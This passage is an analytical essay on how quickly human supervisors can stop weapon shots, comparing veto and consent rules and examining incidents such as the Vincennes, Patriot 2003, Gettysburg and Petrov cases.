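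Supervisors have much less time to act on facts that emerge later. Suppose that an hour before impact, with the missile already in the air, a drone's camera shows families sheltering in the building. According to NAVAIR's *Tomahawk*, a US Navy page, operators can redirect a Block IV by satellite to any of 15 alternate targets or to new coordinates. The group commander can therefore still divert the missile, but the headquarters and the politicians who approved the strike can do so only if somebody orders it to circle while they decide, which a Block IV can do until its fuel runs out. If a missile accepts no commands in flight, nobody can stop or divert it.

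Faster planning also shortens the time a supervisor has to stop a shot. Defense Industry Daily reports that preparing a Tomahawk mission used to take 80 hours and now takes one. If a staff uses the time saved to launch sooner, a four-hour legal review can no longer be finished before launch.

### The chance that a veto arrives in time

Some operators are quicker than others, and the same operator is slower at four in the morning, so "in reach" is a matter of probability, though fixed totals make it look like a yes or no. Jefferson, Coles and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability*, warn that single-number estimates can hide the risk from this variation. They recommend using the full distributions of the time a crew needs and the time it has.

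For the time a crew needs, the NRC recommends a lognormal distribution. Most crews finish near the median time and a few take much longer. The spread, σ, is 0.28 for tasks in nuclear control rooms, which means that about one crew in twenty takes more than 1.585 times the median. If *W* is the window and *T* is the median total delay, then:

chance that the veto arrives in time = Φ( ln(*W*/*T*) / σ )

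Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For the tactical action officer facing the Mach 2.5 missile, ln(28/23) is about 0.197. Dividing by 0.28 gives 0.70, and Φ(0.70) is about 0.76. By the earlier count, the officer could still stop the shot, but about one veto in four would come too late.

A surprised crew at sea probably varies more than a trained crew following a written procedure, so the table also gives results for a guessed value of σ = 0.6.

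| Layer | Mach 0.9, σ = 0.28 | Mach 0.9, σ = 0.6 | Mach 2.5, σ = 0.28 | Mach 2.5, σ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Console operator | Over 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 90% |
| Tactical action officer | Over 99.9% | 98% | 76% | 63% |
| Captain | 99.5% | 88% | 10% | 28% |
| Group commander | 30% | 40% | Under 0.1% | 2% |

When response times vary more, supervisors who can usually stop a shot in time become less likely to do so, because more of them are unusually slow. Supervisors who are usually too late have a better chance, because a few are unusually quick. A navy that needs a dependable veto would do better to give it to the operator than to rely on the captain being fast.

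The table still understates how often the supervisors would be late, because it treats the window as fixed. In an NRC example, a reactor crew typically needs 20 minutes and has 30. The crew is late about once in 7,700 attempts if it always has exactly 30 minutes, but about once in 345 if the available time also varies. For the captain and the slower missile, giving the window a modest spread of 0.2 raises the chance of being late from 0.5 per cent to nearly 2 per cent.

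However, Liang and colleagues report that drivers with more time generally take more time, so the delays depend partly on the window. A tactical action officer who knows that the missile is supersonic will probably answer faster than usual, perhaps with worse judgement. The size of this effect is hard to estimate even for cars, because most reporting consists of averages, as *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) notes.

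A timely answer can also be wrong. The NRC calculates the risks of lateness and error separately and then combines them. If the tactical action officer has a 76 per cent chance of answering in time and misjudges one track in ten, the chance of a correct and timely answer is 0.76 × 0.9, or about 68 per cent.

### After the point of no return

A supervisor can stop a single shell only before it is fired, but can stop a burst partway through. The National Research Council gives Phalanx a rate of 4,500 rounds a minute and a burst of 500 rounds, so a full burst lasts nearly seven seconds. An operator who presses the hold-fire key two seconds into the burst prevents the last 350 rounds from being fired, but not the first 150.

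The Switchblade's operator can abort an attack already under way and then restart it, according to European Security & Defence. The Israeli Harpy seems to be at the other extreme. It circles for hours, searching for enemy radars, and attacks those it finds. Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, writes that the last human decision is the launch, rather than a judgement about the target. The manufacturer told Saxon that a person is always in the loop when its systems acquire targets, but in its promotional material it describes Harpy as detecting and attacking radars autonomously.

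If the promotional material is accurate, the last chance to stop a particular Harpy shot comes before a supervisor can know which radar it has chosen, possibly hours before. Shortening the delays in the chain of supervision would not help, because even an instant report of the target would come too late. Supervisors can only decide where and when to launch.

Where a weapon accepts commands in flight, the link adds its own delay. A geostationary satellite orbits about 36,000 km up, so a signal takes roughly a quarter of a second to go up and come down again. Receiving an image from the weapon and sending a command back therefore takes half a second, before adding the time to compress the video or encrypt the signal. If the whole delay is two seconds, it hardly matters to a group commander who needs 45 minutes, but it matters a great deal when the weapon is diving. At the Switchblade's sprint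 speed, a munition covers about 90 metres in two seconds, and an operator who needs three more seconds to react has to start reacting when it is still 220 metres from the target. Satellites in low orbit remove most of the signal's travel time, but the operator still needs three seconds to react.

Jamming can cut the link altogether. Both armies in Ukraine jam radio signals heavily, and small attack drones often lose contact close to the target, where hills and buildings also block the signal. By 2025, Ukrainian forces were using drones with terminal guidance. The operator marks a target on the video, and software on the drone follows it by camera over the last few hundred metres, even if the link fails.

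The operator still chooses the target, so these drones are not lethal machines in the full sense. But after the drone locks on, the operator may be unable to stop the attack. At 100 km/h, a drone covers its last 500 metres in 18 seconds. With a working link, an operator who needs five seconds to react can break off the attack if, for example, a civilian car pulls up beside the target in the first 13 seconds. If jamming cuts the link just after the lock, the operator can't break off the attack, however quickly they react, and may not even see the car. If this happens in four attacks out of ten, the chance of a successful abort is at most 60 per cent.

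*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) explains that a 2012 American policy, Directive 3000.09, required designers to make a weapon stop, or request further input from its operator, if it could not complete an attack as the operator intended. A drone without a link to its operator cannot request that input. Both armies in Ukraine also fly drones on fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming does not affect, so the operator can still turn the drone away in the last few hundred metres unless the cable snaps.

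## What happens if no supervisor answers in time?

Someone has to decide in advance what a weapon does if no supervisor answers in time, whether because a drone has lost its link or because a gun's captain has not yet replied. A weapon under a consent rule holds fire, and one under a veto rule fires. Waiting longer has the same effect as a refusal once the intervention window closes, because the weapon does not fire while it waits. If commanders never discuss the matter, the programmers decide it, since the software has to do something when time runs out.

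The choice between a veto rule and a consent rule matters most when the supervisor is slow. On the earlier estimates, the frigate's captain would answer in time against a Mach 2.5 missile only about one time in ten. Under a veto rule, the gun would therefore fire at about nine in ten of the tracks the captain would have spared, and under a consent rule it would fail to fire at about nine in ten of the missiles the captain would have shot down. In those cases, whoever chose the rule has in effect decided whether the gun fires.

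Adding supervisors makes the two rules diverge further. Suppose three supervisors each answer in time nine times out of ten. If the gun needs consent from all three, it will fire at a real missile only 0.9³, or 73 per cent, of the time. If each of them has a veto, all three will be late only once in a thousand times. The one-in-a-thousand figure is too optimistic because it treats their delays as independent. Three people looking at the same confusing radar picture will probably all be slow.

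### Command by negation

The US Navy applies a veto rule to its own officers. It calls the arrangement "command by negation", and allied navies call it "command by veto". According to *JP 3-32*, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual on maritime operations, it works roughly like this:

1. The officer in tactical command, who leads the whole force, plans in advance how the force will respond to likely threats.
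2. That officer gives particular jobs, such as air and missile defence, to subordinate commanders, along with the authority to carry them out.
3. When a threat appears, the subordinate responds "without delay" and keeps the officer in tactical command informed.
4. The officer in tactical command steps in only to overrule the subordinate. Otherwise the subordinate's decision stands.

The arrangement exists because ships are often too scattered to consult one another before every action. It does not extend to coordinators, who manage shared resources such as helicopters. They carry out the tasks they receive but may not start an action themselves.

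*Mission Command at Sea and Command by Veto*, an article in the Australian Army's journal, traces command by veto to radar and guided weapons. Before radar, captains could eat and sleep within metres of the bridge and still make every important decision. Radar produced more information than anyone could use on a bridge, so navies set up operations rooms to combine it. Aircraft and missiles then cut the time for acting on it. No captain could stay informed and available around the clock, so captains began to let a warfare officer make the decisions while they listened, in the room or over a communication circuit, and spoke up only to change or veto one.

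Captains mostly delegate defensive actions and planned responses, where a delay could lose them the ship. They never delegate the use of strike weapons such as the Tomahawk to a warfare officer. On Australia's Hobart-class destroyers, the crew can set the Aegis combat system to fire at any threat that meets certain criteria unless somebody intervenes, or to wait until a person acts.

In 2012 General Martin Dempsey, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, treated command by negation as another name for mission command, in which commanders state their intent and let subordinates work out how to achieve it. Schaub (2017), a US Army major, argues in *Mission Command and the United States Navy*, however, that the two have little in common beyond decentralised execution, and that the Navy's doctrine imposes "unnecessary decision-making costs". These plausibly include attention, because a superior with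 a veto has to follow events closely enough to use it, even if they never need to.

Command by negation also leaves a person in charge when the superior is silent. If the frigate's captain says nothing, the tactical action officer can still notice that something looks wrong and hold fire. A gun in automatic mode, however, will fire at any track that meets its stored criteria unless someone intervenes. The operator, the tactical action officer and the captain can all stay silent because each assumes that one of the others has checked the track.

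### Weapons hold, tight and free

When air-defence crews on land have no order about an aircraft, they follow whichever of three weapons control statuses a headquarters has announced. *ATP 3-01.8*, a US Army air-defence manual, and *MCRP 3-30B.1* (2025), a US Marine Corps list of radio code words, define the statuses in nearly the same way.

| Status | Identified as hostile | Unidentified | Identified as friendly |
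|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons free | May fire | May fire | May not fire |
| Weapons tight | May fire | May not fire | May not fire |
| Weapons hold | Only in self-defence or on order | Only in self-defence or on order | May not fire |

Weapons hold is close to a consent rule, because the crew needs an order before it can fire. Weapons free works like a veto rule for unidentified aircraft, because the crew may fire at them unless somebody objects. A headquarters can set different statuses for different weapons, parts of the sky or types of aircraft, so a battery might be weapons free for missiles but weapons tight for aeroplanes. Under all three statuses, even weapons hold, a crew under attack may fire in self-defence without asking anyone.

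A headquarters sends a fire control order to stop a particular shot. "Engage hold" prevents a Patriot missile battery in automatic mode from attacking a specified target, but any missile already in flight continues. "Hold fire" is the emergency version and requires the crew to divert or destroy missiles in flight if the equipment allows.

These orders have no effect if the radio is dead. A unit that loses all contact normally keeps the rules in force at that moment, and its commander takes full responsibility for its fire. Scheduled changes still take effect. For example, a battery on weapons free might lose contact at two o'clock with orders to go to weapons tight at four, and it will make that change on time. But if headquarters learns at half past two that friendly aircraft are returning early, its order to go to weapons tight at once will not reach the battery, which may fire at any of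 the aircraft it fails to identify.

### Authority given in advance

Commanders who expect to be unreachable can also tell subordinates beforehand when they may act alone, as President Dwight Eisenhower did with nuclear weapons. The National Security Archive published the first documentary evidence of this in *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). Burr (2001) later published the instructions, with some passages still secret.

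Eisenhower approved the general authorisation in May 1957, and officials were still revising the detailed instructions in May 1960. The commanders with this authority included the heads of Strategic Air Command and of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic. They could use nuclear weapons if the United States or major American forces abroad came under serious attack and there was no time or no way to reach the president. The authority lasted only until somebody could reach the president or a successor. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*, the documents suggest that Presidents Kennedy and Johnson continued the arrangement.

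The president's silence therefore counted as permission only during an attack. A commander would have had to judge that the attack was real and that the silence was not just due to a broken telephone line. Eisenhower tightened the wording so that nobody would assume the authority "through accident or misinformation". In June 1958 he objected that delegating it to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out". The conditions were still broad. Burr points out that a sudden conventional invasion of West Germany that overwhelmed American forces could have been enough to permit a nuclear response.

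The instructions permitted these commanders to fire but did not oblige them to, so a general who doubted the warning could wait for a better one. A lethal machine has no comparable discretion. It fires if a contact meets its stored criteria and the rule for when no supervisor answers permits a shot.

### When is it better to fire on silence?

A simple calculation helps to choose between the rules. Let *p* be the chance that the contact is hostile, *W* the loss from a wrongful shot, and *H* the loss from failing to fire at a real threat. If the weapon fires, the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*W*. If it holds fire, the expected loss is *pH*. Firing is better only if (1 − *p*)*W* is less than *pH*, which rearranges to:

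*p* > *W*/(*W* + *H*)

If a wrongful shot and a missed threat are equally bad, the weapon should fire without a supervisor's answer only when the contact is more likely hostile than not. If a wrongful shot is nine times as bad as a missed threat, the probability that the contact is hostile has to exceed 90 per cent.

Suppose a frigate's radar shows a track five metres above the sea, approaching at Mach 0.9. A missile would kill 40 of the crew if it got through, and a burst fired by mistake at a false echo, with another ship beyond it, would kill 2 people on average. Firing then minimises expected deaths if *p*, the probability that the track is a missile, is above 2/42, or about 5 per cent. Very little except a missile flies like that, so *p* might be 95 per cent. If no supervisor answers, firing would then lead to 0.1 expected deaths and holding fire to 38.

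The inputs are guesses, but the result holds even if they are far off. If *W* were five times as high, the threshold would be only 20 per cent. If the gun stopped only half of the missiles it fired at, firing would save half as much, and the threshold would rise from 5 per cent to 9. The threshold depends much more on what else the contact could be. If it might be an airliner with 200 people aboard, the threshold is 200/240, or 83 per cent.

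The result is very different for a loitering munition over a town. Its software has identified a man in a street market as a suspected fighter. Suppose that a strike would also kill three bystanders, so a mistaken strike would kill four civilians, and that a fighter who escaped would have an even chance of killing one person later. Then *W* is 4, *H* is 0.5, and the threshold is 89 per cent.

Software would have trouble reaching that figure in a crowd. Suppose it flags 90 per cent of fighters and only 5 per cent of civilians, and one adult in a hundred in the town is a fighter. Among 10,000 adults, it would flag 90 fighters and 495 civilians. Only about 15 per cent of the adults flagged would be fighters, so a munition that fired at them when no supervisor answered would be wrong more than five times in six.

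Even the 89 per cent threshold is too low, because the shot would kill the three bystanders whether or not the man is a fighter. If *C* is the loss that any shot causes, and *W* now covers only the extra loss from a mistake, the condition becomes *p* > (*C* + *W*)/(*W* + *H*). With *C* at 3, *W* at 1 and *H* at 0.5, *p* would have to exceed about 2.7, which is impossible for a probability, so the munition should never fire here without a supervisor's answer. If the man were about to set off a bomb that would kill 20 people, *H* would be 20 and the threshold would drop to 4/21, or 19 per cent.

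*H* should include only the loss caused by not firing now. An army that can find the same fighter again tomorrow loses little by waiting, but the frigate cannot stop the missile once it has arrived.

A supervisor's silence can be evidence that a target is hostile. For example, an unidentified track might be equally likely to be hostile or harmless, and an alert supervisor might object to 80 per cent of harmless tracks and to no hostile ones. If the link works and the supervisor has had time to look, silence raises the chance that the track is hostile from 50 to 83 per cent. If the link has failed, the chance stays at 50 per cent. A regular signal from the supervisor's console would show the weapon's software whether the link was working, but not whether anyone was looking at the screen.

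### Pause, then abort

In a June 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Burak Oktenli, who researches the governance of autonomous systems, proposed a consent rule for grave actions. He argues that when a machine can act before anyone can intervene, human supervision becomes "a formality the enemy can plan around". His proposal begins with a check outside the AI, at the point where it would act. The system may go ahead with low-stakes, reversible actions, such as collecting more sensor data. Before a grave action, it must wait for a limited time and abort if authority has not arrived by then.

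This suits the munition over the market, which can usually circle long enough for a company commander to answer, so pausing has little downside and aborting has not much more.

On the frigate, the same rule could lead to the loss of the ship. The gun would abort against about one in four missiles at Mach 2.5 if it needed only the tactical action officer's approval, and much more often if it had to wait for the captain. Oktenli wants the system to "fail toward inaction" because a strike is irreversible, but the loss of a ship is also irreversible, so inaction is a safe default only where *H* is small.

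The proposal leaves room for an answer, because Oktenli also wants the required authority to depend on the target. His example of a strike that needs a person's approval is a loitering munition attacking near protected civilian infrastructure. In an August article for the Modern War Institute on how a weapon should regain lost permissions, he writes that a short-range defensive system under mass attack needs different terms from a munition near civilians.

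An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief also opposes a single rule for every case, and suggests separating reversible actions from irreversible ones. That distinction would not be enough here, because firing at a missile is as irreversible as striking a market, yet the two cases differ in *p*, *W* and *H*.

Varying the rule requires the software to sort the contacts first. If it mistakes an airliner for a missile, it will also apply the wrong rule when no supervisor answers. The captain can reduce this risk by tying the rule to simple measurements. The gun might have a veto rule for tracks below 50 metres, faster than 900 km/h and coming from the open sea, and a consent rule for everything else. There would usually be time to ask permission for higher aircraft, because they come into view much earlier. But a missile diving from high altitude would also fall under the consent rule.

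### How an enemy can use silence

An enemy who knows the rule can try to stop the supervisor from answering. Under a consent rule, jamming a munition's radio link protects whatever is beneath it. Under a veto rule, jamming stops supervisors from objecting, and decoys can then make the weapon waste its ammunition or fire at the wrong people. The frigate's gun is less exposed to jamming because its operator is on board and needs no radio link.

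Many missiles arriving at once can have the same effect as jamming. Suppose several Mach 2.5 missiles arrive together and the tactical action officer must approve each shot separately, taking five seconds for each. The first approval reaches the gun after 23 seconds and the second after 28, just as the window closes, so the rest come too late. A single approval for the whole group would avoid the queue, but it would also authorize firing on any friendly aircraft the software had wrongly included.

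In his August article, Oktenli addresses the objection that an enemy will jam continuously to create a sanctuary. He replies that leaving a weapon with full authority when its evidence is poor "simply converts uncertainty into permission". A jammed munition could lose permission to attack but still navigate, follow its target, relay data or return. The munition would remain useful, but the objection largely stands, because the target survives for as long as the jamming works. An army can usually accept that when the target is a suspected fighter in a market, but would find it much harder to accept when the target is a launcher about to fire at its own troops.

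Designers could combine the two rules, using a veto rule while the link works and a consent rule when it fails, but the enemy could then influence which rule applied by switching a jammer on and off. Oktenli proposes that the weapon lose permission immediately and regain it slowly, after good evidence has lasted for some time or an operator or independent source has confirmed it. The waiting period is hard to set. If it is too short, a brief gap in the jamming restores permission to fire on poor evidence, and if it is too long, a brief burst of jamming keeps the weapon from firing well after the link has recovered.

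## What happened when supervisors had only minutes or seconds?

Most of the response times given so far are estimates. A few real shots went so badly wrong that investigators examined the recorded data and questioned the people involved, so it is possible to say who knew what, and when. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, and in 2024 the cruiser Gettysburg shot down an American fighter. In a fourth case, from 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov dismissed a false warning of nuclear attack, and nobody fired.

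Of the four cases, only Patriot in its automatic mode could fire without a person deciding to. On the two cruisers, a captain made that decision. But the supervisors in all four cases relied on machines to identify what was approaching, so they faced much the same problem as people supervising an automatic gun.

### An airliner over the Strait of Hormuz

On 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that airlines shared with the Iranian air force. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) gives the sequence of events below. Times are in GMT, three hours behind the ship's clocks, and distances are in nautical miles from the ship.

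| Time | Distance | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 06:43 | – | Vincennes opens fire on the gunboats |
| 06:47 | 47 | The airliner takes off, 27 minutes late, and the ship's radar detects it |
| 06:49–06:50 | About 40 | The ship starts radio warnings; an operator picks up a military identification signal and announces an F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 28 | The ship tells the task force commander it will fire at 20 miles unless the F-14 turns away; he agrees, but tells it to warn the aircraft first |
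| 06:52 | 20 | The captain decides to wait |
| 06:53 | About 15 | A nearby frigate, the Sides, gives the last warning; soon afterwards an operator on Vincennes starts reporting, wrongly, that the aircraft is descending |
| 06:54 | About 9 | The captain fires two missiles, which hit the airliner at 13,500 feet and kill all 290 people aboard |

The military signal that led the crew to label the airliner an F-14 probably came from a real F-14 at the airport. The operator had pointed the identification equipment at the airport and had to move it by hand to follow the airliner. Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes the signal to an F-14, and the investigators thought it plausible that a military aircraft on the ground had sent it. The signal appeared only once, but the crew kept the label. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, but nobody pursued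 the suggestion.

It is harder to explain why an operator reported that the aircraft was descending when his console showed it climbing. He told investigators that he took every chance to speak on the voice circuit because he feared that the senior officers had forgotten the aircraft while they fought the boats. By the end he was shouting. A Navy medical team suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which a person who is sure of what is happening rejects information that does not fit.

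The captain's air-defence adviser passed the report on without checking it, although the console in front of him also showed the true altitude. He said he had "no reason to doubt" the operators. The captain, Will Rogers, was watching the gunboats on a large display that could not show changes in altitude, and relied on what his adviser told him. Rear Admiral Anthony Less, the task force commander, was on another ship and heard only that an F-14 was closing. His headquarters had airline timetables in its operations office, but nobody had plotted them in the room where his staff were following the fight.

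Lack of time only partly explains the mistake. The crew detected the airliner 7 minutes and 5 seconds before Rogers decided to fire, and he knew of a possible threat for about four of those minutes. A captain needs 40 seconds, according to the estimates for the imaginary frigate. But General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, estimated that Rogers really had less than a minute to decide, because the boats and a jammed gun had taken up most of his attention until then.

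Less could also be reached, since he answered a request about three minutes before the shot. But he approved an attack that would happen later if the aircraft kept coming. After that, his silence counted as permission, so a consent rule had become a veto rule. When Rogers let the aircraft pass 20 miles without firing, nobody had to ask Less again.

Another captain, David Carlson of the Sides, wrote in the magazine *Proceedings* in 1989 that he had judged the aircraft to be no threat and regretted not pressing for a second identification. Vincennes had tactical command of his ship at the time, an arrangement that had caused friction before. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes case study*, Carlson's predecessor thought during an earlier encounter that Vincennes was too close to an Iranian frigate, and the situation got worse when Vincennes took control of the Sides.

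The senior officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that the crew would have treated the aircraft as hostile even without the F-14 label, and that a real attacker might also use an airway and hide its identity by sending no military signal. Crist thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal" and censured the adviser. The defence secretary withdrew the censure on Crowe's advice. Crist's view seems more likely, because Rogers had just held fire against his adviser's recommendation, for lack of electronic evidence of an attack, and then gave the order to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent.

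The threshold for firing on silence, *W*/(*W* + *H*), also applies to a captain's decision. If *W* is the 290 people on the airliner and *H* is the 37 sailors who died in the attack on the Stark, firing would be better only if the chance of an attack was above 290/327, or about 89 per cent. Rogers may have believed the chance was that high. His crew had told him that the aircraft was a fighter and that it was ignoring warnings and diving at the ship.

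The false report of a descent later misled people much higher in the chain of command. After the shot, the ship sent Less a report that contradicted its own data tapes. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* notes that Crowe first told the public the airliner had been diving outside its air corridor, when it had been climbing inside the corridor.

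### Patriot in 2003

Patriot crews can let their system fire automatically at ballistic missiles, which may arrive too quickly for any other response. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. They also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March. According to a board of inquiry's findings, published by Britain's Ministry of Defence in 2004, the battery's computer classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. Such missiles home in on radars. The crew sent an identification query and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

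The battalion headquarters was the next level of supervision, but the crew could reach it only by radio through another battery because their own battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. In practice, nobody else could have stopped the shot. The board thought the computer would probably have reclassified the track if the crew had waited, because the Tornado's path was about to change, but waiting would have been hard for people who believed a missile was coming at them. The board also criticised the computer's criteria for covering anti-radiation missiles from all over the world instead of only the few that Iraq might have had.

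The second aircraft was an American F/A-18, which a Patriot battery shot down on 2 April. Paul Scharre describes the incident in *Army of None* (2018). After the loss of the Tornado, crews kept their launchers on standby, so that the system could not fire until somebody made them ready. Then a false ballistic missile track appeared, possibly because of interference between Patriot radars. An officer ordered the launchers made ready in case the crew needed them. The system was still in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready, and the missiles hit the F/A-18.

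If this account is right, standby had worked as a consent rule, though nobody had designed it as one. The officer meant to prepare for a decision but unknowingly made it. A crew that understood how the settings combined could have switched the system out of automatic mode first.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in a report released in 2005. It criticised the equipment used to tell friend from foe, which had also done badly in exercises, and the poor sharing of data between units, which left a battery "very much alone". It also found that Patriot's automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, whereas Iraq fired few missiles and many friendly aircraft were flying. It recommended giving operators more control.

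Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so the two losses amount to roughly one in 20,000. But there were only nine real missiles to engage, so friendly aircraft made up two of the eleven engagements, or 18 per cent. When the system identified a track as a target, the crew therefore had much more reason to doubt it than the low rate of losses per sortie would suggest.

The general in charge of the US Army's air-defence school described a Patriot operator's day as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by a minute of panic. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, studied Patriot crews after the war. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he blamed the army for automating the system without working out what the crew's role should then be, and for training crews in routine drills when they needed practice at judging ambiguous tracks. Soldiers also moved between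 jobs too often to become experts. Testing before the war had shown that the software could misclassify targets.

Hawley's findings suggest that the crew that shot down the Tornado could do little with their minute except confirm the software's classification, because their training had taught them to trust it. An expert who knew that the software made this kind of mistake might have used the minute to check whether the target had the speed and height of an aircraft.

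### Gettysburg and the returning fighters

In December 2024 the Gettysburg was protecting the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman from Houthi missiles and drones in the Red Sea and coordinating air defence for the whole carrier strike group. Most of the times below come from Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the Navy's 152-page investigation. They are in GMT on 21 December, when it was already 22 December in the Red Sea.

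| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 17:00 | The carrier launches strikes on Houthi targets |
| About 18:00 to just after 21:00 | Link 16, the network that shares positions between ships and aircraft, is down |
| Later that evening | The Houthis respond sooner than expected, and the strike group switches some fighters to air defence before sending them back to the carrier |
| 23:25 | Gettysburg fires at a returning F/A-18, whose crew eject; the strike group's lawyer sees friendly symbols on a supposed missile track, and a voice on the radio says "Stop shooting at us" |
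| About 23:26 | Gettysburg fires at a second F/A-18 and narrowly misses |
| Until about 23:30 | The battle watch captain, on the strike group's staff, gives no order to stop |

The crew on Gettysburg thought all the friendly aircraft had landed. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) explains how several sources of information failed at once. The ship had taken no part in planning the strikes, and its crew did not understand when or how the aircraft would return. The watch was changing, and a helicopter landing had reduced the ship's radar coverage. The radar on an early-warning aircraft overhead was faulty, as was the ship's equipment for identifying friendly aircraft. The fighters therefore appeared as "unknown", and the crew took them for anti-ship missiles.

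Some of these faults were weeks old. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, nobody had properly reported them up the chain of command, and the people on watch did not know that the identification system had failed. They took the lack of a friendly reply as evidence of an enemy, although a broken system would also have returned no reply.

The ship's captain, Justin Hodges, made the decision to fire, which the Navy found "neither reasonable nor prudent". It also blamed people above and below him. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) lists failures to spot warning signs, voice concerns and question the ship's technology. The summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) mentions a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for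 speaking up firmly when a superior is about to make a mistake. Fabey's *Investigations highlight mishaps of USS Harry S Truman deployment* (2025) reports that the strike group had spent several hours defending itself, so the crew were probably tired too.

Earlier in the evening, the switch of fighters to air defence had surprised Hodges, and he had called his superiors to raise his concern. The call was a chance to find out which aircraft would be coming back and by what route, although the group was already defending itself against Houthi drones and missiles.

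Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) reports the finding that the admiral in charge of the strike group should have stopped the second shot. There was barely time to do so, because the shots were about a minute apart. By the frigate's figures, a group commander needs 55 seconds if already watching the track on a data link, and 95 if waiting for a radio report. The admiral's staff would have had to understand the first warning almost immediately, but the battle watch captain still had not ordered a halt after almost five minutes. TWZ also reports that people on Gettysburg ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire.

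The strike group was using command by negation, so the admiral's silence let Hodges's decision stand. Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain at the RAND Corporation, told Task & Purpose that superiors must override orders that could be wrong or dangerous. The lawyer noticed the friendly symbols but was an adviser and could not give the order. Everyone who could give the order acted as though they needed to be certain that the report was right before giving it. Temporarily holding fire would have been a safer response to "Stop shooting at us" than waiting, although it would have carried some risk with real missiles in the air.

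Practice might have made the staff quicker. Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group, and a shortage of tankers had cut a joint exercise from ten days to two. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk building up in the group. Weeks earlier, he could have acted on the faulty equipment and missed training, although he could have done nothing in the minute between the shots.

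Friendly fire has continued in the 2026 war with Iran. Abraham (2026), in *Iran war*, counts four American fighters apparently lost to it. CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026) quotes Central Command, which attributed a loss on 4 December to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* (2026) describes a pilot who ejected after Kuwaiti friendly fire. The Navy took almost a year to publish its report on Gettysburg. Without similar detail on who was supervising these shots and when the supervisors knew of them, it is impossible to say who could have stopped them.

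### Petrov's telephone call

Petrov's case concerns nuclear weapons, but it is one of the few well-known cases in which a supervisor in the middle of a chain rejected a machine's report. The Soviet Union published no investigation, so the story comes mostly from interviews he gave years later, including to the Washington Post in 1999 and the BBC in 2013.

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Petrov was the duty officer at a bunker near Moscow that received data from early-warning satellites. The computers reported a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. They rated the warning at their highest level of reliability. Petrov's job was to assess it and inform his superiors, who would inform the political leadership. Within minutes he telephoned headquarters and reported a malfunction. He told the BBC that he did not know he was right until 23 minutes later, when nothing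 had happened. Later explanations attributed the false alarm to sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

He had doubts because he thought an American first strike would surely involve more than five missiles, and because the satellite system was new and he did not fully trust it. Operators could not see any missiles on the satellite images, although his instructions told him to rely on the computers. He also thought his civilian education had helped, because his colleagues were professional soldiers who had learned to follow orders. Even so, he said he had never been certain.

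Petrov's situation was easier than Rogers's in one respect. If the missiles were real, Soviet ground radars would detect them some minutes later, so if he had wrongly dismissed the alarm, the leadership would have lost time but might still have learned of the attack. His superiors could also have questioned the alarm, and some analysts doubt that they would have launched anything on satellite data alone. Whether he prevented a war is therefore hard to know, but he did keep a false alarm from going up the chain with an officer's endorsement. Each person above him would then have had less time to judge it and apparently better evidence that it was real.

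### Machine, window, information or deference?

| Case | Time available | Main error | Who had better information | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | About 7 minutes | Wrong identity and altitude | Operators with the altitude on screen; captain of the Sides | Nobody checked the consoles or pressed the point |
| Patriot, Tornado | About 1 minute | Wrong classification by the computer | Possibly the battalion headquarters | The crew had no direct link |
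| Patriot, F/A-18 | Probably very little | False track, and a misunderstood setting | Nobody in the battery | – |
| Gettysburg | Hours before the first shot, 1 minute before the second | Friendly aircraft shown as unknown | Aircrew and strike group staff | Warnings came late and nobody acted on them |
| Petrov | Some minutes before radar could confirm | False launches reported by satellite | Petrov and the operators checking images | Petrov reported a malfunction |

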